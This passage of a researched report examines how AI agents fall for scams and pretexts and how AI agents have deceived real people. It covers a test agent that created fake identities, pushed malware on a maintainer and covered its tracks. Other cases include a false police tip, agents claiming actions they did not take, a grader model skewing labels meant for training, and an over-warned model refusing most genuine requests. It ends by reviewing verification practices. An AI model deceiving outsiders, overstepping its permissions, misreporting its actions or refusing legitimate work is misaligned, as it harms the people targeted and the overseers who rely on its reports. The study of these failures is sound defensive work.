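He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SEA*, measured how often such deceptions succeed. They built simulated payment, shopping, messaging and other apps, and wrote 320 scams, half in Chinese and half in English, with advice from anti-fraud specialists. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 played the scammer and could only send messages to the agent. A scam succeeded if the agent transferred money or gave away sensitive information.

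All 11 models fell for some of the scams. In Chinese, the success rate ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In English, where the researchers did not test GPT-6, it ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. The models also ranked differently in the two languages. GPT-5.4 fell for 18.1% of the Chinese scams and 43.1% of the English ones, while Gemini 3.1 fell for a smaller share in English. A bank that tested its agent in only one language could be badly wrong about its safety in another.

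The scams had four levels of difficulty. At the first two, the scammer knew little about the user, and the agent could call relatives who would truthfully deny the story. At the third, the scammer knew a lot and the agent had nobody to ask. At the fourth, accomplices answered the agent's calls and confirmed the lie. The scams' success rate rose sharply at the third level, which suggests that being able to check the story was the agents' main protection. But the scammer also knew more at that level, so the loss of a check may not explain the whole rise.

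The agents seldom checked claims even when they could. In the Chinese tasks, they verified on average about 14.5% of the claims they could have checked, and the best agent verified 31.6%. At the fourth level, some agents did call a relative to check, but they reached an accomplice instead and then paid with more confidence than before.

Scammers often began with a small request, such as a ¥50 registration fee, and then asked for thousands. The agents tended to judge each payment separately. The man who telephoned the restaurant in Kentucky had escalated his requests in a similar way.

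The agents also claimed to have taken actions they had not taken. One said it had called the police, though it had used no tool that could have done so. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 such claims across the 160 Chinese tasks. This fault is particularly serious in a gatekeeper, because a supervisor who reads that the agent has verified a caller will probably not check again.

A warning in the instructions helped some models resist the scams. With such a warning, GPT-5.4 fell for only 0.6% of the Chinese scams, but it refused 55% of genuine requests in a separate test. He et al. trained Qwen3-8B against an attacker that kept changing its methods. The trained model still fell for 38.8% of the scams, but it refused only 5% of genuine requests.

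Suppose ten of 1,000 requests are scams. At these rates, GPT-5.4 with the safety prompt would almost certainly stop all ten but refuse about 545 genuine requests, while the trained model would let about four scams through and refuse about 50 genuine requests. An institution would have to decide whether stopping about four more scams is worth refusing almost 500 more genuine requests. An agent that checked doubtful requests instead of refusing them could avoid much of this tradeoff. The trained model verified and then completed 77.5% of the genuine requests, while most of the other models did so for less than 28%.

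An agent can also meet a pretext on a web page, without exchanging messages with anyone. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-source systems that let a model use a browser. The study combined five kinds of lure, such as urgency or a forged trusted identity, with four harmful results, such as giving away a card number. It also varied how well each lure fitted what the agent knew and what its user had asked for, giving 100 set-ups in total.

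The deceptive pages succeeded 67.5% of the time on average, and more than 80% of the time when they forged a trusted identity. The systems ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so these figures are out of date for current agents. As a defence, an added program checked before each risky action whether the page was consistent with known facts and whether the action served the user's goal. It cut the attacks' success by up to 78.1% and added 7.7% to the running time. This defence may stay relevant to newer agents because it doesn't need to recognize a particular trick. For example, giving a card number to a page that only promised a survey is suspicious however convincing the page looks.

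### Genuine senders without permission

Verifying senders' identities would have stopped the false owners, but it does not stop a genuine sender from asking for too much. Every sender in the experiments from *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* used its real identity. One agent agreed to help prepare a briefing, and another then pressed it to release the briefing to outsiders, which the user had not allowed.

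In 60 matched pairs of runs, the agreement, the request and the user's permission were the same, but in one run of each pair the other agent also cited the agreement as a reason to go ahead. The receiving agent asked for an unauthorized release in 43.3% of runs without that citation and 96.7% of runs with it. It still got the facts in the briefing right, so checking only the quality of its work would not have revealed the unauthorized requests.

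In a separate comparison, the rate of unauthorized requests rose from 47.5% to 76.25% when the agent could see where a report came from. It fell to 15% when the agent also received checks of the evidence and instructions to compare each action with the user's permission. A separate program made the same comparison before carrying out any action and blocked all the remaining unauthorized requests. These results come from one small model, Qwen3-4B, and two invented tasks, so the percentages probably don't apply to larger models. The program's success depends much less on the model, because a persuasive message can't change the record of what the user has allowed.

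### A checker with a stake

An institution might use a second AI model to check the first, but the checker's answers may depend on how they will be used. Lynch and colleagues gave models 18 transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether Claude had followed the instruction. The correct answer was always no. In one version, they told the models that developers would use the "no" answers to train future models not to refuse in this way. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When they told it that developers would train against the "yes" answers instead, it was wrong in 16.7%.

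Mythos Preview had a reason to prefer the wrong answer, like a duty manager who wants an excuse to lock the technicians out. A stricter definition of following instructions reduced its wrong answers to 6.7%, but it then usually gave no usable answer. When the researchers kept the original definition but let the models decline to answer, the Claude models still gave wrong answers in 4.4% to 26.7% of attempts. Models from other companies made far fewer of these errors under the original prompt. However, the transcripts concerned mass surveillance and the treatment of AI systems, which Claude models often treat as moral issues, so other models might fail on subjects they more often treat that way.

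The same weakness could affect the tests of deception, because AI models scored those too. GPT-5.5 decided which runs in the simulated offices counted as leaks or sabotage, and Opus 5 classified the runs in the UK institute's experiments, including its own runs. Lynch and colleagues have published their transcripts, so others can check the labels against what the models did.

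## What AI agents have done to real people and institutions

A few AI agents have sent false or hostile messages to people outside simulations. In the most serious known attempt at deception, in July 2026, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 invented several people and used them to pressure a real software maintainer to approve harmful code. The maintainer had nothing to do with the test the agent was taking, and nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. UK AISI later replayed this attack.

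### The invented supporters

The maintainer looked after an open-source project, which is software whose code anyone can read and use. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer has to approve it before it takes effect. The new code may then reach everyone who installs the next version. The maintainer could therefore approve a change that the agent couldn't approve with its own tools, much as the guard company could lock a door.

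The agent's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small network the institute had built. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, explains that the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route. After its other attempts failed, the agent noticed that a computer on the test network was contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It guessed that the computer downloaded software from one project. If that project's maintainer approved a harmful change, the agent could expect the code to reach the computer.

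The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the agent then studied the developers' public profiles, opened several GitHub accounts and proposed a change with harmful code hidden in it. It praised the change from accounts it controlled and emailed developers under false names to persuade them to approve the change. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent also sent people files and tried to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code.

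A GitHub user then warned publicly that the change contained malware. The agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and claimed that the harmful part had got in by accident. It told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." It arranged more endorsements and, according to the institute's summary of its reasoning, timed them to look like independent feedback. It also considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the change.

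The endorsements were false corroboration, but the maintainer didn't have to rely on them because he could read the code. The guards in the server-room example couldn't do the same, because an email saying that a pass is no longer valid contains nothing to inspect. The maintainer also had time to check, since a proposed change can usually wait for days without harming anyone.

The attack could still have succeeded. UK AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment for examining malware. Someone less suspicious might have run it on an ordinary computer.

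### The alarm

The maintainer's refusal kept the code out of the project, but staff stopped the agent only after an unrelated alert. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team saw data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the proposed change. They ended every run of the test within an hour of the alert. The unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, so the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three days.

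The security team was watching for odd network traffic, not for lies, so it might never have been alerted if the agent had used an ordinary connection. An agent writing from a company mailbox, like the one that emailed the guards, would produce no odd traffic. The institute acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and it is now adding some.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

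The institute had run the challenge 122 times with seven models. When it reviewed the runs, it counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine runs in 43 is about 21%, but this isn't the rate at which Mythos 5 invents people to deceive someone. The 19 actions also included others, such as planting hidden instructions for AI coding tools, and most were part of one agent's sustained effort.

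The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these accounts, so they had false identities available without having to think of creating them. The Record adds that agents shared login details, and that one wrote rules for the others about sharing solutions and not using up their common allowance of requests.

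This cooperation matters for pretexts too, because agents that find each other's notes on a public website can share the work without agreeing on a plan first. But in this case the notes were public and stayed online, so investigators also had a record of what the agents had done.

### Test conditions and ordinary use

The institute gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards (filters that block hacking) to measure the models' full capabilities. It says that the public cannot buy the models in this configuration. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought it needed to. The task was also a hacking exercise, so the agents had orders to attack something, which an office assistant would not have.

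In some runs, the misconfigured instructions led the agent to believe it had to go outside its scope to solve the challenge. An almost impossible task may push a model towards extreme methods. But UK AISI found this didn't fully explain the behaviour, because in some other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still went outside its scope.

The missing safeguards probably mattered more in this attack than they would in most pretexts. Anthropic studied three similar incidents from its own tests and found that the cyber filters on one of its public models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three. But those filters screen for hacking, and the email to the guards contains none, so a company couldn't rely on them to stop an agent from impersonating its facilities director.

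### What Mythos 5 took to be real

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If it believed this, it did not intend to trick a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues doubt that it honestly made this mistake, partly because in the replay experiments the model usually kept attacking even when its notes described the maintainer as a real outsider.

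The cover-up doesn't show whether the agent thought the maintainer was a real person. Even if it thought the maintainer was a character, it would still have needed the maintainer's approval and so had the same reason to hide the harmful code and pretend it was an accident.

The Record reports that Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarize Mythos 5's reasoning, and that at one point the smaller model refused to continue, writing that it would not help with plans involving social engineering. The institute took the refusal as evidence that the reasoning was deceptive. The refusal does suggest that Mythos 5 wrote plainly about manipulating people. But a plan to manipulate fictional characters would have looked much the same, so the refusal does little to show whether Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was real.

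On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had attacked outside systems during tests, and said that the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation and wrote that it had been wrong to draw firm conclusions from the models' statements about their own beliefs.

One of those incidents also shows that an agent may not stop even if it recognizes that its target is real. Claude Opus 4.7 realized it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. In the server-room example, an agent might know that the guards were real people and still assume it was allowed to give them orders.

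### Two assessments of the same incident

The institute and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October 2026. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) treats the attack as a failure of both the test's security and the model's alignment, meaning that the model did not reliably act as intended or respect its limits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count of nine runs out of 43. The company called the episode "a serious failure of alignment" and, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), described the fake identities as "a severe form of dishonesty".

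Anthropic's blunt verdict on its own model is somewhat more credible because the company had a commercial reason to be lenient. The agreement between the two analyses adds less credibility, since the teams used the same transcripts and discussed their findings with each other. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is also reviewing the incident.

The two bodies disagree about why newer Claude models attacked less often in replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the two possible explanations as better training and better recognition of tests. Only better training would protect a guard or a maintainer outside tests.

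Unlike the incidents just before it, the July attack involved an attempt to manipulate people. At the institute, the agent lied to people and altered the evidence. Semafor notes that the models in the earlier incidents had made "no obvious attempt to con humans", and that under its constitution, Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". Anthropic's September study also found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence.

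In one incident in the September study, Mythos 5 got further without deceiving a maintainer. It published a harmful package in a public software library that didn't require anyone's approval, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter a real security company's database. The attack that needed a person's approval failed, but two cases can't establish a rule.

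### A false tip about a murder

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, a week before the attack on the maintainer began, Philadelphia police received a tip through their website about unsolved murders. The writer said "I may have information regarding this case," reported seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch.

Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, made up a tip about an unsolved homicide and sent it to Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. One of the pages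 described the homicide and had a tip form, which the model filled in and submitted.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) says the company notified the police on 7 October, but Anthropic's own report gives 8 October. The police found the tip in the website's records only after that notice. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded to police. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

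The tip was a false report to the police, attributed to a witness who did not exist. A detective who believed it might have spent hours investigating it, whatever the model had intended. The police objected that an AI system had presented an invented account as coming from someone who knew about a killing.

Nothing in this incident suggests that Haiku 4.5 planned to steer the police, or that it wanted an arrest, a search or anything else detectives could provide. It came across the case on a randomly chosen page, which contained no description that anyone could be matched to. It named no suspect in its tip. It asked the police to reply, but they could not have done so because it left the name and contact fields empty.

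Anthropic says Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task", but that its view may change with further analysis. This explanation fits the facts, since an agent trying to send officers to a particular address would need to supply the address, and would probably also give a witness's name and a working phone number.

Such tips could still be a problem in large numbers. One vague tip wastes little time, but an automated test can visit thousands of pages, and each agent that submits a practice tip through a real police form makes genuine tips harder to find. This tip was labeled as spam without anybody realizing that a machine had written it, and a more detailed one might have reached the detectives.

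### Forms sent to government websites

The Philadelphia tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups, including sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted on real websites. Fortune reported another such case, in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before that step.

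Anthropic has not named the agency, and says it left out detail to protect the organisations involved. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the forms contained false statements or what the agency would have done in response. If the details were made up, the forms could be false reports like the Philadelphia tip. Even if the details were true, the agency might wrongly assume that a person had decided to send the forms. In either case, the forms would be a pretext only if the agent was trying to get the agency to act.

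Institutions use forms to receive instructions. A person can fill one in to cancel a licence, report a neighbour or request an inspection, and an official may act on it without speaking to anyone. An agent with a browser can fill in the same forms without needing a synthetic voice or a hijacked mailbox.

The other three groups involved computer systems more than people. Models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around limits on fetching web pages, and reached data behind a fee or an access token. In one example from Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. The model didn't ask any official, so it didn't deceive one with a false story.

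Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. That description also fits the July attack on the maintainer. It doesn't fit the Philadelphia tip well, because nothing was blocking Haiku 4.5, which did what it had been asked to do in a place where it should not have. Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe than other incidents it had disclosed and says they had minimal impact.

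Anthropic says it briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It has also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works, and it built tools that blocked all the disclosed cases in testing. Blocking known cases is easier than catching new ones. Also, an agent that handles a company's email can't do its job without contact with people outside the company.

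### An attack on a maintainer's reputation

In another case, a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, rejected a change proposed by an agent running on software called OpenClaw. Anthropic recounts that the agent then published a personalized attack on him to coerce him into reversing his decision.

The matplotlib maintainer knew what the agent wanted and why it was attacking him, so the attack was not a pretext towards him. The agent at the institute had tried to keep its target from seeing any conflict. Reading the code could expose that agent's lie, but checking would not have removed the pressure on the maintainer, who needed colleagues to support his decision.

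An agent could still combine pressure with pretext. For example, it might publish false accusations against a maintainer so that his employer would discipline him. The employer would then be acting on a pretext, even though the maintainer could see what was happening. An agent that failed to fool one person might try to fool someone with power over them.

### Sorting the cases

| Case | Apparent aim | Setting | Outcome |
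|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source maintainer, July 2026 | Win approval for harmful code by deception | Hacking test with real outsiders | The maintainer refused |
| Philadelphia tip, July 2026 | Complete an example task | Automated test on live websites | Marked as spam, no police action |
| Government forms, disclosed October 2026 | Unclear | Anthropic's tests or internal use | Forms submitted, minimal impact according to Anthropic |
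| Matplotlib maintainer | Reverse a rejection through pressure | A real software project | The agent published the attack |

Only the July attack on the maintainer combines a false story, a real person with authority, and clear signs that the agent wanted him to act on the story. The attack failed, and it happened under unusual conditions. It is good evidence that an agent can devise such a plan without a human suggesting it, but not of how often agents would do so in ordinary work. In August, UK AISI saw "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios".

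No agent in these cases got police, soldiers or security guards to act on a false story. The Philadelphia tip came closest to involving them, but it never reached an officer. Hoax calls have sent armed police to the wrong address, but people chose to make those calls, even when they used AI to produce a voice.

The lack of a successful case is weaker evidence than it may seem, because most of these incidents came to light through the records of the organisations that ran the agents. Philadelphia's police had the false tip for more than 11 weeks without knowing what it was. Developers also don't always volunteer what they find. In a related report, Bot Mutiny says Google's Gemini guessed its way into three companies' websites during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Stored logs may also contain older, undiscovered incidents, and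 the UK institute has begun scanning about 40,000 of its past test runs for similar behaviour.

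## Which verification practices have worked

Unlike the maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted, most people who receive a pretext have no code to inspect, so they need to check who sent the request, where the money would go or whether anyone else can see the emergency. Banks record their payments and losses, so there are reasonable figures on how well payment checks work. Phone calls like the one that would have stopped the guards may work well too, but there are hardly any figures on them.

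### Calling back

The recipient of a request can check whether the supposed sender made it by contacting them through an independent channel. For example, the guards' duty manager can ring the facilities director, which usually takes a few minutes, or several hours if she is on a plane.

Regulators widely recommend calling back to verify a request. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* tells British customers to hang up on anyone who claims to be from their bank and asks for money, then ring the bank on its public number or on 159, a shared anti-fraud line. The *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) of the OSMP, the French observatory for payment security, also advises calling back when in doubt, and says French banks are studying a short number like 159.

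Neither gives a measured effect, and there seems to be no published trial comparing staff who had to call back with staff who didn't. The evidence consists of single cases, such as the assistant manager in Kentucky who ended the deception by calling her real boss. These cases show that a call can expose a lie, but they don't show how often busy staff make the call when a rule requires it.

In one of the best-documented cases, a city government office in Oregon wired more than $6 million to a fraudster's account in April 2025. The FBI had asked for a freeze on that account a month earlier, after the elderly house buyer in Missouri sent money to it, so the receiving bank asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions. The instructions were forged, and the sending bank recalled the money.

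The account's history, rather than anything odd in the forged instructions, prompted that check. Companies should therefore require a call before certain acts, such as paying a new account or cancelling a pass, however ordinary the request looks.

The rule must also cover what happens if nobody answers. An agent that can read the director's calendar could send its order just after her flight leaves. The guards might then stop anyone new from entering the server room, but leave the technicians where they are until she lands.

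### Second approvers and code words

Requiring two people to approve an act tests whether a second person with authority also thinks it is right. In a payments department, one employee enters the transfer and another releases it. The second approval takes minutes if that person is at the next desk and perhaps a day if they are away. Companies and auditors often recommend requiring two approvals, but nobody seems to have measured how many pretexts this stops. In the closest experiment, nurses could consult colleagues, and only two of 18 prepared the overdose.

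The main weakness of two-person approval is that both people may look at the same forged papers. Each may also check less carefully because they are relying on the other. A second approver is more useful with a separate task, such as finding the purchase order.

A code word tests whether a caller knows something that an impostor shouldn't. The check takes seconds, and the Ferrari executive improvised a version of it by asking about a book. Code words are often recommended, but their effect has not been measured. An agent that reads a mailbox can find a code word written in an email there, and anyone who overhears a code word can use it until it is changed. The check also fails if staff are unwilling to refuse a superior who claims to have forgotten the word.

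### Signed requests and police portals

Some technology companies ask police to submit data requests through an online portal instead of by email. The company can then check an officer's identity at registration, rather than at night while someone's life may be at risk. Police can also sign a request digitally with a secret key. The company then uses a matching public key to confirm, in less than a second, who signed the request and that nobody has altered it since.

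Both methods are promising, but apparently no one has published an evaluation of how many forged requests they stop. A hacker who controls an officer's mailbox may be able to reset the portal password and log in, unless login also requires something that isn't sent to that mailbox. A request with a valid signature could still falsely claim that a child is missing.

### Authenticated phone numbers

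Fraudsters can make a call appear to come from a bank's real number (spoofing). French law requires phone companies to prevent this. The caller's phone company attaches a digital signature to each call, and the companies that carry the call onwards check the signature and must cut off the call if the signature is invalid. The system has been largely operational since January 2025 and takes none of the recipient's time.

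Security measures in the telecoms sector have pushed fraudsters towards ordinary mobile numbers, which are easier to recognize as not belonging to a bank, according to the Banque de France's *À l’occasion de son dixième anniversaire, l’Observatoire salue la maîtrise globale* (2026). OSMP adds that fraudsters also exploit messaging apps and social networks.

But fraud that works by manipulating the victim rose by 34% in 2025, to €516 million. It might have risen further without the new system, whose effect nobody has isolated. French police learned of 640 forged transfer orders against companies and public bodies in 2025, down from 680, but total losses rose from €36 million to €43 million, which raised the average loss from about €53,000 to €67,000.

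Some spoofed calls still get through, because the system depends on every phone company checking properly. In June 2026, French operators began testing an additional rule. They block any call that appears to come from a number that banks use only to receive calls, such as a line for reporting stolen cards.

Even perfect authentication would prove only which number a call came from, so an agent using the company's own phone system would pass.

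### Matching names to accounts

When someone enters a new payee, many banks now ask the payee's bank whether the name matches the account number. The possible answers are "match", "close match", "no match" and "verification not possible" (Banco de España, *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025*, 2025). The payer sees the answer before sending the money. Worldline, a payments company, measured an average response time of about 0.7 seconds (*Verification of Payee is now live in the Eurozone*).

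Britain's six largest banking groups introduced Confirmation of Payee in 2020. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) compared the third quarter of 2020 with later quarters to estimate the check's effect on the scams it could plausibly stop, such as false invoices and impersonation of chief executives.

| Later quarter | Change in money lost | Change in number of scams |
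|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2021 | −10% | −35% |
| Fourth quarter of 2021 | −17% | −43% |
| First quarter of 2022 | −16% | −21% |
| Second quarter of 2022 | No discernible effect | No discernible effect |

Fraudsters may have adapted. Some banks told the regulator that criminals were persuading victims to get round the check, and there was evidence that other criminals had moved to banks that didn't offer it. The banks without the check handled less than 5% of the money sent through Faster Payments, Britain's instant payment system, but received 15% to 20% of the money lost to the relevant scams.

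This movement of scams also makes the early results look better than they were, because the regulator measured the fall relative to banks without the check. Suppose that banks with the check and banks without it each start with 100 scams, and ten move from the first group to the second. The banks with the check then have 90 scams and the others have 110, so the check appears to have cut fraud by 18%, although there are still 200 scams in total.

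Accidental payments to the wrong account fell by 35% in the first full year. Unlike people who mistype an account number, fraudsters change their methods to defeat a check.

In Britain, the check now covers more than 99% of Faster Payments. Wider coverage might make it much more effective. A company that provides such checks told the Payment Systems Regulator that fraud and misdirected payments had both fallen by more than three quarters in another European country where nearly all banks took part. The regulator thought Britain might see a smaller drop.

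A European rule has required the name check since 9 October 2025. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Payments* (2026) reports that the fraud rate on instant transfers in Italy was 38% lower in the second half of 2025 than in the first. The Bank of Italy attributes the drop to stronger fraud prevention by banks under European rules that include the name check. But the check was compulsory for less than half of those six months, and the rate had already fallen by about 24% in the first half of the year. In a survey reported in Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*, half of the people who had noticed the check said it had helped prevent incorrect transfers, though most of these may have been typing mistakes rather than fraud.

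False alarms are a serious problem. *Verification of Payee successfully implemented across Luxembourg's financial sector*, from the country's banking association, ABBL, reports that in early results 14% of transfers produced no match and another 7% could not be verified. In Italy, about four in every 100,000 transfers are fraudulent. If a bank had Luxembourg's no-match rate and Italy's fraud rate, it would issue 14,000 "no match" warnings for every four frauds, so at most one warning in 3,500 would concern a fraud. Customers who see that many harmless warnings will probably learn to ignore them.

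Companies may not see the warnings. Worldline reports that many have opted out of the check for bulk payments because it didn't fit their internal procedures. Many companies pay their suppliers in bulk, and those payments may include one for a forged invoice. The check would also have passed the Latvian company that Rimasauskas registered in Quanta's name.

### Delays, recalls and liability

A bank can hold a suspicious payment for hours or days while someone investigates. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold such payments for up to 72 hours longer than usual. Some evidence suggests that speed helps fraudsters. In France, fraud accounted for €41 of every €100,000 sent by instant transfer in 2025, compared with about €1.50 for all transfers. But companies use slower transfers for large routine payments, which would lower the second figure even if speed made no difference.

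The evidence is a little better for cheques. OSMP says that extra controls, such as waiting before crediting an unusually large cheque, quickly proved effective. According to the Banque de France, better detection of fraudulent deposits helped stop 41% of cheque fraud in 2025. Neither source measures the effect of waiting on its own.

A delay helps only if someone uses the time to verify the request. Holding each of the Arup transfers for a day, for example, would have saved the money only if someone had also called the London office.

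If the victim has already sent the money, their bank can try to recall it. The FBI has a team that asks receiving banks to freeze stolen money and traces it if the thief moves it to another account. In 2025, the team handled 3,900 cases involving attempted thefts of $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%.

A typical victim's chances are much worse than that. The FBI received more than a million complaints of internet crime that year, with losses of $20.9 billion, so the frozen money equaled about 3% of the total. The team needs to hear of a theft quickly and know where the money went. Arlington, which took months to discover its fraud, got almost nothing back. Thieves can also make freezing harder by splitting the money. Some use a hijacked account to send 50 or more payments to different banks at once, which an AI agent could easily organize.

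Who asks for the freeze also matters. In August 2025, home buyers sent more than $449,000 to someone impersonating their lawyers. The real lawyers tried to contact the receiving bank without success, but after the FBI team asked for a freeze, the bank confirmed that it was holding the full amount. The delay could have been costly, but a bank has good reason to be careful about such requests, because a deceiver could falsely claim that an honest company's account held stolen money and so use the bank to stop the company paying its staff.

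One of the largest measured effects came from changing who pays for fraud. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims who are tricked into sending money. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, an evaluation for the regulator, found that losses then fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The firm's *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) found that stronger controls seem to have made some payments more difficult, with limited evidence of wider harm. The policy gives banks more reason to check payments and lets them choose how. A guard company that had to compensate wrongly removed technicians would also have more reason to ring the director.

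### Checking an emergency

Dispatchers can't wait three days, and there is little measured evidence for the practices recommended to them. Asking the caller questions takes seconds and can continue while officers drive. The dispatcher in Kansas did this well, but nobody seems to have measured how often such questions separate hoaxes from real calls. An agent making a hoax call could look up a library's name and opening hours while it talked. It would have more trouble with a question about something that isn't online, such as what is on the noticeboard by the entrance, but the dispatcher would need someone on site to confirm the answer.

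Calling the address takes about a minute. If a librarian answers and says that everyone is reading quietly, that is strong evidence against a shooting in that room. A call to a private house is harder to rely on, because someone held at gunpoint may say that all is well. It is also riskier, because a ringing phone could give away a person who is hiding. Checking a live camera avoids both problems, if the dispatcher has access to one there. No published study seems to have evaluated either practice.

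Some police forces keep a registry of likely swatting targets. Seattle began one in 2018. Residents who fear a hoax can add a note to their address, and the call-taker passes it on to the officers, who still respond. This takes almost no time, but it can't protect people hoaxers choose at random. Someone who abuses a partner could also register their home so that the police doubt a real call for help. A warning also helps only if it changes how officers act, and the one Axeel Melendez says he gave dispatchers in Tucson did not protect him.

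Dispatchers can learn from shared alerts which false stories are circulating. The best evidence for these alerts comes from the Center for Internet Security itself, which reports that its warnings during the university hoaxes of August 2025 helped one company avoid an evacuation. It does not say how many hoaxes the warnings defused. Its written report came out on 27 August, two days after the last of the ten calls it covered. The centre now charges a membership fee, so a small police force may not receive the alerts. It also recommends that institutions write a procedure in advance for responding to swatting, which is sensible but has not been evaluated.

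Starting the response while checking continues is the practice best supported in theory, because a check that delays nobody has no downside in the earlier formula. The most dramatic example of this practice comes from nuclear warning.

### The false missile warning of 1979

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Screens at other command centres, including the Pentagon's, showed the same attack. The data came from a training scenario that had got into the live warning system.

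Officers called an emergency conference and compared the screens with data from the satellites and radar stations that would have picked up a real attack. None had detected a launch. The officers established within about six minutes that the warning was false. By then, fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had left without him on board.

The command centres all showed the same thing because they depended on the same computer, so their agreement was no stronger evidence than a single report. The satellites and radars were separate, so checking them gave the officers data that the error had not affected. The same comparison helped expose false warnings from a faulty computer chip the following June.

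The first steps were also reversible, since a fighter that takes off unnecessarily can land again. They carried some risk, because an opponent who sees aircraft taking off may think they are preparing to attack. But they gave the officers time without committing anyone to a launch.

This was an accident, and nobody was trying to corrupt the radar data or keep the officers away from it, so it is weaker evidence about deception. A deceiver who could forge the sensor readings as well as the screens would have defeated the check. The principle still works for much smaller decisions. For example, a guard who receives an email about the server room can look at the room's camera or ask the technicians for their work order.

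### Training people to spot deception

Many organizations send their staff imitation phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who clicks. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested this on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. Over eight months in 2023, the researchers sent the employees ten different imitation emails. They randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page if they clicked.

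Phishing training at the hospital reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. The choice of email mattered far more. Some emails fooled 1% or 2% of recipients, while others fooled more than 30%. Employees who had recently completed the hospital's compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

One reason is that few people learned anything. Typically only about 10% of recipients clicked on a given email, so the rest saw no lesson. Of those who did see one, more than half left within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter finished it. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

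Earlier results from phishing training were no more encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed about 14,000 employees for 15 months and offered half of them a lesson after they clicked. In that half, 801 people clicked on at least two emails, compared with 647 in the other half. A smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that training could make employees overconfident. Ho and colleagues note that its trained employees did no better than those who received only a warning about the consequences of failing again, so being reminded of the danger may matter more than the lesson.

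These trials measured clicks on links, which office workers make many times a day with little thought. They don't show that training a guard to ring the director before removing anyone is useless. A guard can follow that rule without recognizing a lie, and the training would be worth testing in the same way.

### One forged order, two checks

Suppose that the guard company now requires a call to the director and approval from a supervisor before anyone removes people from a client's building. The call misses 10% of forged orders, perhaps because the duty manager is in a hurry and rings the number in the email. The supervisor misses half. If the two checks fail independently, the share of forged orders that get past both is:

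0.10 × 0.50 = 5%

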